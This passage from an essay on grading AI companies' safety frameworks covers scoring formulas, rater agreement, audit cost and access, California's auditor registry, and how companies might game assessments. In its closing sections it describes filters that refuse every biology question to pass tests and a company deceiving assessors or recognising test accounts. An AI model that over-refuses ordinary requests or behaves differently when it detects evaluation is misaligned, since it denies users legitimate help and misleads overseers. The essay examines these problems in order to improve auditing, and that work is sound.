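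Birch, another invented company, has a vague framework that earns a D, worth 40%. Its filters did much better than Alder's in the same test, and the assessors rate its results "substantial", worth 67%. Birch's average is 53%, so Alder ranks higher even though its model is easier to misuse. Alder could also raise its average to 67% by improving only the wording of its framework.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against a single overall grade, partly because a framework could score an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else without deserving praise. Because readers may average the grades anyway, the paper suggests a formula that gives each category a weight and multiplies the results together.

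Multiplying penalises a very low score more heavily than averaging does, but the weights in this formula would not make any category matter more, because they multiply every company's total by the same number. Without them, Alder scores 0.80 × 0.33 and Birch 0.40 × 0.67, which both come to about 27%. Alder no longer ranks first, but a customer still can't tell from the totals which company has the weak filters.

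### Objections to rating results

Results ratings and text ratings both depend on judgement, so critics who find results ratings too subjective could object to text ratings as well. The two teams disagreed about Alder although they had the same evidence, and a different choice of disguised requests could have produced a better or worse figure. For text ratings, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Their researchers reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained, which probably improved the scores but does not show how often independent raters would agree.

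Double rating would measure that, though only roughly in such a small field. If two teams agreed on 8 of 10 ratings, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. If they agreed on 24 of 30, the range would narrow to about 61% to 92%. The assessors could reach 30 ratings by having both teams rate a few promises at every company.

Cost is a more practical problem. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers charge more for longer reviews, and that managers and lawyers also have to spend time on them. They suggest that companies first do an internal review and fix what they find. This would save the outside reviewer time, but it would make the company look better than it usually is, so the reviewer should see the internal findings too.

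Each year, an assessor could test only the promise whose failure would do the most harm and two others chosen at random. Because the company would not know which two to prepare for, it would have a reason to take all of its promises seriously. Tests through customer accounts are also fairly cheap compared with several months of work inside a company.

Access is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit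 from more demand for audits, so their admission of these limits is more credible.

Any results rating published today could therefore be wrong because the company deceived the assessors. Assessors should state their level of access beside the rating and limit their conclusions to what they could check. Testing Alder's filters required no internal access, but the adherence findings relied on the company's logs and minutes. Companies' terms of use may also forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith.

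Organisations and methods for this work are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for regulating AI for leaving measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions much less developed than its other parts. Most of what the scheme would need to work did not exist yet.

California has begun to build some of it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September that the state had passed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a state agency will bring together working groups to set standards for the verification organisations, and nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit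 without registering. The registry could keep out incompetent auditors. But if California defines an audit too broadly, the registry could also discourage independent researchers from running the unannounced tests that companies are least able to influence.

Companies will also try to do well on whatever assessors measure. Alder could train its filters on the assessors' old requests or learn to recognise their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures rather than only checking the company's, and that they protect their criteria from gaming. Changing the requests each time would help, because Alder would then need filters that work against attacks it has not seen.

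Even a secret test can reward the wrong behaviour. Alder could get a perfect score by refusing every question about biology, which would make the model useless to students and doctors. The assessors should mix in harmless questions and report how many the filters refuse. They should also check whether Alder is neglecting other risks, since a company that knows it will be tested on biology may move staff away from cybersecurity.

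The most serious objection is that outsiders may be able to rate only the framework's text well, since few of them can see what happens inside the company. A rating based on guesses about what happens there could be worse than none, because readers might trust it more than an admission that outsiders don't know.

This is right for some promises. An assessor who has seen nothing of a company's security should publish the text rating and mark the results "not shown". But outsiders can test the safeguards on any model they can use and check whether a company has published what it promised. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI received credit in the text rating for what it had written, and anyone could have found that the model card was missing.
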